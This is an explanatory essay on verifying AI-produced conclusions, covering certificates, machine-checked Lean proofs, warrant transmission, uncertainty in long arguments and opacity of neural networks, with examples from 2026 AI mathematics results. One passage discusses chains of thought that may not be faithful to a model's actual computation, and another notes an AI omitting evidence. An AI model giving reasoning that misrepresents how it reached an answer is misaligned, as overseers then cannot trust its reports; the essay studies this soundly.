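# Whether an AI system's conclusions can be verified through its reasoning

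## What does it mean to verify a conclusion indirectly?

Verifying a conclusion means establishing by a check that it is true. A direct check tests the conclusion itself, by observation, calculation or comparison with a known answer, without relying on the argument for it. When a direct check is too expensive, too dangerous or impossible, people verify the conclusion indirectly by checking something else that bears on it, such as the premises and steps of the argument or the reliability of the source. Courts and scientific referees did this long before computers existed. AI systems have made indirect verification harder because they produce conclusions with arguments that hardly anyone can read, through computations that nobody can follow.

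How much a direct check can verify depends on the conclusion. Suppose an AI system reports that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone can multiply the two numbers by hand and compare the results. The mathematician Frank Nelson Cole did this at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in October 1903. *From number theory to e-commerce* (Corry, 2015) describes him silently working out both sides at the blackboard. According to the Mathematical Association of America, Cole said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". His audience could check the result without knowing how he had found them.

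A theorem with a very long proof can't be checked so easily. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that one of its unreleased models had proved that Yang–Mills theory rests on sound mathematics. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof in ordinary prose runs to 1,147 pages, and the five physicists OpenAI asked to assess it said they "do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. No measurement or single calculation could confirm the theorem in place of the proof.

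An AI system might forecast that a 10% rise in a country's minimum wage will lower employment among people under 25 by 1% within three years. One partial direct check is to wait three years and count how many people under 25 have jobs, but the government has to decide whether to raise the wage before then. The count would also show only what happened with the higher wage, while the forecast compares that with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

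### Four indirect routes

One can test a conclusion indirectly by checking its consequences. Physicists had tested Yang–Mills theory this way for decades, and most assumed it was sound because its predictions match the data, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* explains. Mathematicians still had doubts, because physicists use simplifying approximations to get their predictions and the open question concerned the theory without them. Testing consequences always leaves some untested, and it can't rule out rival conclusions that have the same consequences. If young people's working hours fall in the first six months after the wage rise, that would fit the forecast, but it would also fit an ordinary recession.

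The more familiar way to verify a conclusion indirectly is to check the argument's premises and steps, where a step is one inference from stated claims to a further claim. This requires someone who can read the argument. In September, OpenAI announced a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that, under the equations describing fluid flow, a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said of the 166-page manuscript, "The paper is not written for humans," in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), a report by the American public broadcaster NPR. Even a reader who finishes an argument has usually accepted some premises from other people's work and may have missed a bad step. Checking the reasoning is also better at confirming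 a conclusion than refuting it, because a broken step ruins the argument but leaves the conclusion undecided, and many true theorems have had faulty proofs.

A certificate is extra output that lets a checker confirm an answer with less work than finding it took. For example, Cole's two factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 are a certificate that the number is composite (has divisors other than 1 and itself). ProofWiki's *Factors of Mersenne Number M67* notes that Édouard Lucas had shown this in 1876 without finding a factor. Anyone who wanted to be sure had to follow Lucas's argument until 1903, when Cole's factors reduced the check to one multiplication.

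Showing that a number is prime takes a cleverer certificate. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI system, whether N = 474,397,531 is prime. Claude first wrote a one-line program that tried every divisor up to the square root, about 21,781, and answered yes. A sceptic still had to trust the program. When the user asked for more, Claude supplied a Pratt certificate, which consists of the prime factors of N − 1 (2, 3, 5 and 251, with 251 appearing three times) and a "witness", the number 46,305,020. The checker raises the witness to the power N − 1, divides by N and confirms that the remainder is 1. The checker then repeats this with the power (N − 1)/p for each prime factor p, and confirms that the remainder is not 1. If every check succeeds, the powers of the witness leave N − 1 different remainders before they repeat,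 and none of these shares a factor with N. Since there are only N − 1 nonzero remainders, they include every positive number smaller than N, so none of those numbers except 1 can divide N, and N is prime.

Each power takes a few dozen multiplications. The arithmetic doesn't check the theorem that connects it to primality, which the user in Bowers and Ludäscher's dialogue asked about next. Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, extends the idea to whole proofs by testing whether each line of a formal proof follows by the permitted rules. According to NPR, OpenAI published Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result and the code passed, so few mathematicians think the result is wrong. Somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement is the one people care about, which is the part of the Yang–Mills work that the five physicists checked.

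Finally, a reader can check the source's record instead of the argument. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical preprints by an AI model. It withdrew three the next day, after a sign error had invalidated the argument in one of them and affected two others, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Those 17 papers are a little over 2% of the total, but this figure covers only the faults noticed by then, and some of the revisions dealt with citations. A better figure of this kind would help a reader decide how much to trust the next preprint, but it would not verify the preprint itself. For the wage forecast, a record of earlier forecasts on similar policies may be the best check available, if the system has one.

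In philosophy, "indirectly verifiable" is a term from a debate about which statements have meaning. A. J. Ayer, who brought the Vienna Circle's logical positivism to English readers, held that a factual statement has meaning only if observation can bear on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* gives the definitions from the second edition of his *Language, Truth, and Logic*. A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with other observation statements it entails a further one that those others do not entail alone. It is indirectly verifiable if together with certain other premises it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not entail alone, provided that each premise is analytic (true by its meaning), directly verifiable, or independently provable as indirectly verifiable. The logician Alonzo Church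 showed in 1949 that every statement counts as meaningful under these definitions. His proof uses three observation statements O₁, O₂ and O₃, none of which follows from the others, and any statement S. The University of Notre Dame's *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004) uses "The Absolute is lazy" for S. The compound "(not-O₁ and O₂) or (O₃ and not-S)" is directly verifiable because together with O₁, which rules out the left half, it entails O₃. Together with S, which rules out the right half, the compound entails O₂, so S is indirectly verifiable unless the compound entails O₂ alone. In that case "O₃ and not-S" also entails O₂, so not-S is directly verifiable, and S is meaningful because its negation is.

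Church's argument doesn't undermine indirect verification in the sense used here. Ayer wanted to separate meaningful statements from nonsense, and he tested a statement by its consequences. Someone deciding whether to believe the wage forecast already knows what it means and wants to know whether the premises lead to it.

### What "the AI's reasoning" can mean

Much current AI consists of language models, which are programs that take a stretch of text and compute which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next. The program adds a token and repeats the process with the longer text until it has written a whole answer. Many models write out some working before they answer, and this working is called a chain of thought. Bowers and Ludäscher give a short example in which they asked Claude whether 131 is prime. The chain of thought lists 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 and states that none of them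 divides 131. It then gives the square root of 131 as about 11.45, which means no larger prime needs trying, and concludes that 131 is prime.

"The AI's reasoning" could refer to the argument in that text, to the computation that produced the answer, or to the training that shaped this computation. The argument about 131 is a good one, and anybody can repeat the five divisions. But the model may not have computed anything like five divisions. 131 may have appeared in many lists of primes in its training data, and the model may have written down the divisions without using them to reach its answer. Researchers call the match between the text and the computation faithfulness. The argument shows that 131 is prime whether or not it is faithful.

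A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the written paper, Hindustan Times reports. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The checker's approval therefore applies only to the code, and a mathematician who wants to rely on the 166-page paper needs other grounds for trusting it.

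OpenAI says that about 10,000 agents, copies of the model working at the same time, exchanged messages for 88 hours and wrote some 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. If four tokens make about three words, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 700 years to read them all, and the text doesn't include the arithmetic behind each token. A different model, GPT‑6 Astra, then spent 17 hours on the Lean version.

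OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August and moved the agents to a further trained version during the effort. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on the same problem with AI tools that included OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work before its release, but "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. That possibility affects who deserves credit for the ideas, but not whether the proof is valid.

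### Opacity

Long before language models, philosophers of science encountered computer simulations whose computations were too long for a person to follow. Paul Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" when that agent "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, found "know" and "relevant elements" too imprecise. On their reading, the relevant elements are the steps of the justification, and a process is opaque to an agent who can neither access nor survey all of these steps. Surveying a justification means checking every step by some set of rules, so the justification must be finite and the checking must end in finite time. How much checking is feasible depends on the agent.

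Durán and Formanek's formula for opacity requires both that a person lacks access to the steps of a process and that they cannot check them. Their discussion suggests that one failure is enough, since they stress that a person with full access to every step will probably still be unable to check them all. This looser reading is the useful one for AI. Opacity also depends on the person. In Durán and Formanek's example, a program that prints "hello world" is transparent to someone who knows how a processor's circuits work. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) starts with a bank customer whose credit card application "the system" has refused. The customer cannot find out why, though perhaps the bank could. Müller argues that when the system learns from data, the experts may be no more able to find out than the customer.

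A language model's steps are hard to interpret even though the whole system is stored on a disk. The model runs on a neural network, which passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the total. If the inputs are 0.8 and 0.3 and the weights are 1.5 and −2, the sum is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, which anyone who has the weights can check by hand. But a reader can't tell from this sum whether the 0.6 has to do with divisibility by 7, the grammar of the question, or something people have no word for. Nobody chose the weight 1.5 to express anything. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them to make the network's output fit its examples a little better. A large model has billions of weights, each of which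 affects answers on many subjects, and a single step in a written argument may correspond to a calculation spread over a great many of them. In the one-line program for 474,397,531, by contrast, a reader can point to the part that does the dividing and say why it is there.

This does not quite fit Durán and Formanek's definition. In a simulation, the machine's instructions can be treated as steps of a justification because a programmer had a reason for each one. But someone who recomputed every product in a neural network would show only that these weights give this output for this input, and would still have no reason to think the output true. Durán and Formanek respond to opacity with computational reliabilism, which looks for evidence that the process is reliable instead of trying to survey it.

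An opaque computation does not by itself rule out verification. Cole's audience could check his factorisation without knowing how he had found it. But opacity separates whether an argument supports its conclusion from whether the checker is justified in saying so, two questions that run together when one person reads another's short proof. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that with Claude's help he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a central unsolved problem in mathematics. He offered about 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional proof, which he said would be too long for any human to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" a day later. Whether the argument supports the conclusion depends on its premises and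 steps, regardless of whether anyone has examined them. Whether the checker is justified in saying so depends on what the checker did and how often such checking goes wrong. A reader who skims a flawless proof is not justified in approving it, while a careful referee may have been justified in approving a paper in which somebody later finds a sign error.

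## When does checking premises and steps verify the conclusion?

Checking an argument verifies its conclusion if the check gives the reader warrant, which is whatever entitles a person to believe a claim. The reader must have established the premises and understand every step. Each step must be valid, meaning that it cannot lead from true claims to a false one, and no step may be missing. The reader's warrant for the premises must not already depend on the conclusion. Even the short argument that 131 is prime can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others.

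The argument that 131 is prime rests on dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the primes up to its square root, and getting a remainder each time. A reader who accepts the method but never does the divisions knows only that 131 is prime if they all leave remainders. The same text about 143 would read just as well, since the square root of 143 is about 11.96 and the same five primes would need checking. But 143 is 11 × 13, so the premise that dividing by 11 leaves a remainder would be false.

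An invalid step can lead from a true premise to a true conclusion. Dividing 2¹³⁰ by 131 leaves a remainder of 1, and someone might conclude from this alone that 131 is prime. Every odd prime p passes the same test, with 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by p, but so does the composite number 341, which is 11 × 31. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, or 3 × 341 + 1, it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341, and so does its 34th power, 2³⁴⁰. This is why a Pratt certificate needs its further powers as well as the first one.

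A missing step is a gap that some true claim could fill. Suppose the text lists the five divisions and then concludes "so 131 is prime" without mentioning the square root. The unstated claim that no prime above 11 needs trying is true for 131 but false for 221, which is 13 × 17 and so isn't divisible by any of the five primes. A reader who accepts the argument for 131 without checking that claim could accept the same argument for 221 and wrongly conclude that it is prime.

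A reader can also fail to follow an argument that is complete and correct. Someone who has never learned why the square root matters can recognise each line from a textbook and agree with it. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013), a premise justifies a conclusion for a person only if that person knows that the conclusion follows. In a long argument, the reader must also remember having checked the earlier lines.

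Finally, suppose the reader skips the division by 7 because they remember seeing 131 in a list of primes and infer that 7 can't divide it. Every line is true, every step is valid and the reader understands all of it, but they accept one premise because they already believe the conclusion, that 131 is prime. If the number had been 133, which is 7 × 19, and a misprint had put it in the list, the check would still have passed.

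### Premises that already need the conclusion

Circular support is usually harder to spot than that. The British philosopher Crispin Wright begins with an argument that isn't circular: Jones has eaten a large risotto of poisonous toadstools, so he has absorbed a lethal dose, so he will soon die. The meal is evidence that Jones absorbed a lethal dose, and therefore evidence that he will die. Philosophers say that the warrant transmits from the premise to the conclusion.

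The American philosopher Fred Dretske described a case in which checking the premises and steps does not seem to verify the conclusion. A visitor to a zoo sees what look like zebras in a pen and believes that they are zebras. Zebras aren't mules, so the visitor infers that the animals are not mules disguised as zebras. The step is valid, but the visitor has done nothing to rule out a disguise, since disguised mules would look the same.

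Dretske concluded, as *When Warrant Transmits* explains, that a person can have warrant for a premise, see that it entails a further claim, and still lack warrant for that claim. This is hard to accept, because it means that valid reasoning from well-supported beliefs can fail to support its conclusion. Wright's diagnosis doesn't require accepting it. He points out that evidence often supports a claim only with the help of background information. A boiling kettle shows that the liquid is at about 100 °C only if the liquid is water and the kettle isn't on top of a mountain. Similarly, the animals' appearance supports the claim that they are zebras only if the visitor already has some warrant for thinking that nobody has disguised mules. The visitor may well have that warrant from knowing about zoos, since painting mules would be expensive, pointless and easy to expose, but going through the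 argument doesn't add to it.

A small calculation supports Wright. Suppose that before looking, the visitor gives a 49% chance to zebras, 1% to disguised mules and 50% to animals that don't look like zebras. Seeing zebra-like animals rules out the last possibility, which leaves zebras at 98% and disguised mules at 2%. The evidence doubles the probability of the premise that the animals are zebras, but lowers the probability of the conclusion that they are not disguised mules from 99% to 98%. In 2006, the philosopher Roger White gave an argument of this kind about attempts to prove by looking at one's hand that one isn't a brain in a vat.

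The main reply comes from James Pryor, who holds that an experience justifies believing what it seems to show unless there is some reason for doubt, so nobody needs to rule out deception first. On his view, G. E. Moore's proof of an external world ("here is a hand, so there is a material world") transmits justification. It fails only as a way of persuading people, because anyone who doubts the conclusion will also distrust the premise. Pryor may be right about eyesight in ordinary life, since the alternative seems to require everyone to have grounds for dismissing hallucinations before believing they have hands. The calculation about the zebras is still a difficulty for his view. His view also helps less with AI systems, because evidence of error cancels the default he describes, and people already have plenty of evidence that language models make errors.

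Suppose the wage forecast rests on the premise that, in studies of earlier rises, youth employment fell by 1% for every 10% added to the minimum wage. A user asks the same model whether the studies really found this, and it answers yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from the philosopher Marc Alspector-Kelly, in which someone asks an informant whether she is sincere. She will say yes even if she is insincere, so her answer can't show whether she is. Likewise, if the model learned a distorted picture of the studies in training, its answer will probably reflect the same distortion when the user asks about them again.

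Unlike the insincere informant, a model gives somewhat different answers from one run to the next, so a second run may catch a slip in the first. How much this helps depends on how often the model would confirm a false premise. Suppose that 90% of premises are right, and that the model confirms 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Confirmation then raises the probability that a premise is right from 90% to 0.855/(0.855 + 0.08), or about 91%. If the model confirmed right and wrong premises equally often, the probability would stay at 90%. If it confirmed only 5% of the wrong ones, the probability would rise to over 99%. These rates are invented, and real ones can only be found by testing.

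Different evidence for the same premise can verify a conclusion when repeated questions cannot. In another of Wright's cases, Jessica and Jocelyn are indistinguishable twins. Someone who sees a girl who looks like Jessica can't use this to show that she isn't Jocelyn. A passport in Jessica's name can show it, although the premise ("this is Jessica") and the step are the same. For the wage forecast, opening the studies and reading the figures would serve the same purpose as the passport.

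Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sees a related circle in justifying a network's output by displaying the functions that produced it. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals. Showing that the network relied on the curve of somebody's mouth doesn't justify the belief that the person is a criminal. "Circular" seems a little strong, since the display does establish which features affected the result and could even expose a bad reason, as it does here. But the premise that the curve of a mouth has anything to do with crime is about people, and inspecting the network can't verify it.

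### The arithmetic of long arguments

Premises are rarely certain, and an argument passes their uncertainty on. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, defines the uncertainty u of a claim as one minus its probability and explains a theorem that she credits to the logician Ernest Adams. If premises A₁ to Aₙ entail a conclusion C, then

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ).

A conclusion that follows from its premises can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of each premise's chance of being false, because the sum counts every case with a false premise at least once. Edgington pictures two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, lying lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. They must overlap by at least 0.7. Likewise, two claims with probabilities of 90% and 80% have at least a 70% chance of both being true.

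An argument with 50 claims at 0.1% uncertainty each therefore has a conclusion that is at most 5% uncertain. This limit holds however the claims depend on one another, which makes the theorem useful for an AI-written argument, where one misunderstanding may have caused errors in a dozen lines. A checker who is unsure of a step can add "this step is valid" to the list of claims and count its uncertainty too.

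The guarantee soon disappears as an argument gets longer. Adams and Levine prove a partial converse in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*. If the conclusion needs every premise, its uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or 100% if the sum is larger. A lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner reaches this limit. Each claim of the form "this ticket will lose" is 99.9% certain, but together the claims entail that no ticket will win, which is false.

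A conclusion drawn from many uncertain premises can still be reliable if it would hold even with some of them false. In Adams and Levine's example, 629 of 1,000 people tell a telephone survey that they are Democrats. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on every answer. "At least 600 are Democrats" is false only if at least 30 of the 629 gave a wrong answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 6.3 of the 629 are wrong on average, so the chance of 30 or more is at most 6.29/30, or 21%, however the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance is less than one in a hundred billion. The near-certainty people feel about such a conclusion thus comes from assuming independence, which is itself a claim about the world. Adams and Levine call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it looks like pure logic but has no support without such an assumption.

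When the conclusion needs every step, independent errors are worse than errors that occur together. If 200 steps are each 99% likely to be right and their errors are independent, all 200 are right with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If either every step was right or none was, the figure would be 99%. Adams's theorem allows anything from 0 to 99% here, because the steps' uncertainties add up to 200%.

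The 13% is the probability that the argument is sound, not the probability that the conclusion is true. A sound argument guarantees its conclusion, but a bad argument can also have a true one, as 131 is prime even though the argument from 2¹³⁰ fails to show it. Suppose the conclusion would still have a 60% chance of being true if some step were wrong. Its overall probability is then 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.6, or about 65%. Finding a wrong step lowers this to 60%, because the argument no longer supports the conclusion but any other evidence still counts. A failure can count slightly against a conclusion, for instance if able people have tried for years to prove it and every attempt has failed at the same place. In that case, the evidence is the record of failed attempts and has to be weighed as such.

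### Checking the check

A reader who finds no error might still have missed one. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that this thought eventually destroys all belief. The rules of mathematics are certain, he wrote, but the people who apply them are fallible, so they should consider how often similar calculations have gone wrong. Even a proof then gives only a probability. Hume's mathematician grows more confident each time he goes over a proof, more still when his friends approve it, and most when the learned world does. Merchants trust the accountant's skill but also the "artificial structure" of the accounts, by which Hume probably meant double-entry bookkeeping, where every sum appears twice and the totals have to agree.

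Few people would dispute the argument so far. Hume then observed that our estimate of our own reliability is also a judgement and may be wrong. Reason obliges us to correct for that, then for possible error in the correction, and so on without end. Each correction reduces our confidence, and "No finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated *in infinitum*", so eventually we have no leaning either way. Hume thought the reasoning was correct and that people escape it only because nature makes them stop. After the second round of correction, the thought becomes too strained to affect what they believe.

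The arithmetic is wrong as it stands, because an endless series of losses can have a small total. If the first doubt lowers confidence in a belief by 5 percentage points, and each later doubt lowers it by a twentieth as much as the one before, the total loss stays below 5.3 points.

Corrections also need not lower the probability. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid raised this objection long ago, and Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, illustrates it with a quadratic equation. Someone who has got 95% of such equations right in the past will lose $1,000 if their answer to this one is wrong, so insurance against a mistake is worth $50. The 95% may be inaccurate, but it could as easily be too low as too high. Some of Hume's defenders answer that the doubts widen the estimate instead of lowering it, until it covers every value and means nothing.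 Millican (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on David Hume, 2024-25*, replies that nobody has worked out this defence rigorously.

His own objection is more basic and seems right. How much to trust the solution depends on the solver's record at solving equations, and that record stays the same however well the solver assesses their own judgement of it. Another round of reflection is useful only if it adds new information. For example, the solver might have notes showing that their past estimates of their own reliability were too high. They could then cut the 95% to 90% and pay $100 for the insurance, though their answer to the equation wouldn't change. It is hard to think of a realistic case in which a fourth or fifth round would affect anything.

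*Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who called Hume's argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius", but most recent writers on the argument have thought at least some of it defensible. The first round of Hume's reasoning holds either way. Our confidence in a check should depend on how often such checks have been right, so a person who approves an AI system's argument needs some idea of how often such approvals are wrong.

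### Accepting every step without accepting them all

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, imagines an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author admits in the preface that this one must contain some too. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they can't all be true. A reader could likewise believe each of the 722 preprints that OpenAI released in October 2026 and still expect some to be wrong.

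Makinson suggested that each belief can be rational even when the whole set isn't, with the unwelcome result that an author who wants a rational set of beliefs has to give something up. Almost half a century later, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he accepted that people may sometimes reasonably keep an inconsistent set. He also described the rule for joining two accepted claims into one as "lossy". Edgington thinks the problem comes from treating belief as all or nothing. If belief comes in degrees, joining two nearly certain claims loses very little confidence, but joining a thousand can lose nearly all of it, as Adams's theorem predicts.

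The paradox matters more for a proof than for a book. A false statement on page 40 of a history usually doesn't undermine page 90, but a proof without redundancy needs every line to be right. Suppose a proof has 1,000 lines, each 99.9% certain, with independent errors. A referee who passes any line that is at least 99% certain will pass them all, although the chance that they are all right is only about 37%. Accepting the proof on these grounds would be unreasonable, but so would rejecting any particular line.

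One remedy is to require more certainty about each line as the proof gets longer. To keep the total uncertainty below 1% over 1,000 lines, each line must on average be at least 99.999% certain. A human reader is unlikely to reach that level by reading each line once, so long proofs need redundancy, repeated checks by different people or a mechanical checker.

### Steps that further evidence can overturn

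Adams's theorem applies to valid steps, which most arguments outside mathematics don't have. Those arguments are defeasible, which means that the premises support the conclusion but further information could outweigh them. A chain of good defeasible steps can therefore lead to a bad conclusion. In a valid argument, further information may show that a premise is false, but it can't break the link between the premises and the conclusion.

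Edgington contrasts a test with a tennis tournament. If Mary is 90% likely to get a higher mark than John, and John is 80% likely to get a higher mark than Sue, then Mary is at least 70% likely to get a higher mark than Sue, because marks rank all three. But if those are the chances that Mary beats John at tennis and that John beats Sue, nothing follows about how likely Mary is to beat Sue. Sue's game may be perfectly suited to playing Mary, so Sue could beat her even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue.

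Arguments about policy often resemble the tennis example. Suppose a government wants to know whether cafés on university campuses will cut jobs after a rise in the minimum wage. An AI system reports that nine in ten campus cafés are small businesses, and that eight in ten small businesses cut jobs after the last rise. It concludes that a campus café will probably cut jobs, perhaps with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Now say there are 1,000 small businesses, of which 800 cut jobs, and 100 campus cafés, of which 90 are small businesses. Both premises are true, but all 90 cafés could be among the 200 small businesses that kept their staff, maybe because students with higher wages bought more coffee. Then at most 10 of the 100 campus cafés cut jobs, and the AI system should have concluded that a campus café probably won't.

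Each step was reasonable on the information given, and someone checking the steps against the statistics would have found no mistake. The error was in the multiplication, which used the share of all small businesses that cut jobs (80%) instead of the share of small campus cafés that did (zero). If A means that a business is a campus café, B that it is small and C that it cut jobs, the argument used P(C | B) where it needed P(C | A and B). Someone checking a defeasible argument therefore has to look for evidence it left out, as well as checking what it states. A system that selects its evidence badly can omit such evidence without writing anything false.

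Adding a premise such as "campus cafés respond to wage rises as other small businesses do" would make the argument valid. *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* shows that one can in principle move all of an argument's uncertainty into its premises this way, but argues that human argument doesn't work like that. Adding the premise helps a checker see the weak point but doesn't strengthen it. That premise is now the doubtful part, and nobody can judge it without looking for the missing evidence.

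Arguments that are valid in standard logic can have the same weakness. *The Logic of Conditionals* (Adams, 1965) gives the example of someone who expects John on the 10 o'clock plane and infers that if John isn't on it, he will be on the one at 11. This is valid in propositional logic, which treats "if P then Q" as true whenever P is false. But nobody should reason this way, because a person who learned that John wasn't on the 10 o'clock plane would withdraw the premise and have no idea whether he would be on the 11 o'clock one.

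Even where the conditional probabilities are correct, adding premises makes the conclusion's probability less precise. Suppose a conclusion is 80% likely if a certain finding holds, and the finding is 90% certain. We don't know how likely the conclusion is if the finding is false, so its overall probability could be anywhere from 72% to 82%. If the 80% depends on three findings holding together, each 90% certain, the range is 56% to 86%. Wallmann and Kleiter's *Degradation in Probability Logic* studies this effect in several common forms of argument. Adding supporting detail to a forecast can therefore make it less informative even if it becomes more persuasive.

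### Is only a direct check real verification?

Arguments can fail in many ways, but direct checks also rest on assumptions. Durán points out that someone who looks through a microscope relies on the laws of optics used to build and calibrate it, on their own training in recognising what they see, and on other scientists who can accept or reject the observation. Wright lists assumptions behind any inquiry, including that the inquirer's faculties work normally, that the instruments are reliable and that the circumstances suit the method. Counting how many people under 25 have jobs means trusting thousands of survey answers and a method for projecting from them to the whole country.

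Some philosophers hold that people are entitled to certain beliefs without supporting them by further beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* discusses versions of this view from Dretske, Wright, Tyler Burge and Christopher Peacocke. If they are right, a direct check can rely on one's eyes and memory without further support, and so can the check of an argument, since reading a proof uses the same eyes and memory. If they are wrong, both kinds of check need further support. Either way, this gives no reason to count only direct checks as real. An argument with ten premises, each 0.1% uncertain, leaves at most 1% uncertainty, which makes it more reliable than a laboratory test that is wrong 2% of the time.

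Mistakes in a direct check are often easier to notice than mistakes in reading an argument. Multiplying Cole's two factors by hand takes 108 products of single digits, since one factor has nine digits and the other twelve. At an error rate of 0.1% for each product, the chance of a slip somewhere could be as high as 11%. But a slip would almost certainly produce a number other than 2⁶⁷ − 1, so the person would notice and start again. A reader whose attention lapses at a bad step in an argument tends to see nothing unusual and carry on to the conclusion.

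## Does a machine-checked proof verify a result no human can follow?

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s by reducing the problem to 1,834 finite graphs and checking them by computer. In each graph, a dot stands for a region and a line joins two dots whose regions share a border. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, report that the checking took a supercomputer over a month.

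Duede and Davey describe the computer's task as confirming that each graph can be coloured with four colours. That simplifies the mathematics, since the graphs are small pieces of maps and easy to colour on their own. If some map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map, and Appel and Haken showed that it would have to contain at least one of the pieces. For each piece, the computer had to show that if the map contained it, one could shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours and turn that colouring into one for the original. The smallest map therefore can't contain any of the pieces, so no map needs five colours. The outline is short, but nobody can go through all the cases by hand, and by 2024 nobody had found a proof that a person could check without a computer.

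### Experiment or reasoning?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof had made mathematics partly empirical. Anyone who accepts the theorem, he thought, must assume that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. This is an assumption about equipment, and reasoning alone can't establish it, just as it can't establish that a thermometer is accurate. Tymoczko agreed that people know the theorem is true but denied that they know it a priori, which means without support from observation.

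Tyler Burge replied in 1998 with a comparison to memory. A mathematician in the middle of a proof may wonder whether she has already proved a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one), remember that she has, and carry on. She doesn't need to test her memory first. Her support for the lemma is the reasoning she remembers, not the fact that she remembers it. Otherwise, as Duede and Davey point out, mathematical papers would have to include claims about their authors' memories.

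Burge calls memory a resource for rationality, along with eyesight when a person uses it to read a proof. People are entitled to believe what such a resource gives them unless they have a reason for doubt. A thermometer doesn't qualify, because trusting it goes beyond reasoning. On Burge's view, Appel and Haken's computer is such a resource because it did what they would have done, only faster. At any point, they could have said which graph the computer was working on and what it was doing with that graph. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent. Its users had to test the machine to find out that it worked, but the tests aren't premises of the proof, just as a mathematician's eye test isn't a premise of the proofs she reads.

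The two views differ less in practice than they seem to. Tymoczko wants evidence that the computer is reliable, while Burge asks only that there be no evidence against it. But there is some evidence against computers in general. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong. Someone who knows about such cases has a reason for doubt and must answer it with evidence, for instance by running the program again on a different machine. Burge seems right that the reliability of computers isn't part of the proof, but Tymoczko also seems right that a person would have to bring it up if anyone challenged the result.

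### From a network's verdict to a stored proof

Duede and Davey then replace the program with a neural network. Suppose a mathematician trains one on graphs that other people have sorted into four-colourable and not, and it never makes a mistake in tests. She gives it the 1,834 graphs, and it reports that all of them can be coloured. She may know which graph it is processing, but not how it evaluates that graph. Duede and Davey conclude that the network hasn't done any reasoning for her. Its past success gives her inductive support for the theorem, but not mathematical knowledge. If the network reported instead that one graph couldn't be coloured, she could check that graph herself and learn from her own check that the theorem is false.

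Something similar has happened with cap sets. The points in a cap set have coordinates of 0, 1 or 2, and no three different points may add up to zero in every coordinate, where 3 and 6 count as zero. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2) add up to (0,3), so a cap set can't contain all three. Researchers had a language model write programs that construct cap sets, scored the programs and gave the good ones back to the model to improve. They eventually got a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Duede and Davey think a mathematician can easily check such a set. Any two points determine a third that can't be in the set with them, so the obvious check goes through all 130,816 pairs and looks for the third point each time. Unless the set has a pattern that shortens the work, most mathematicians would want a computer for this too.

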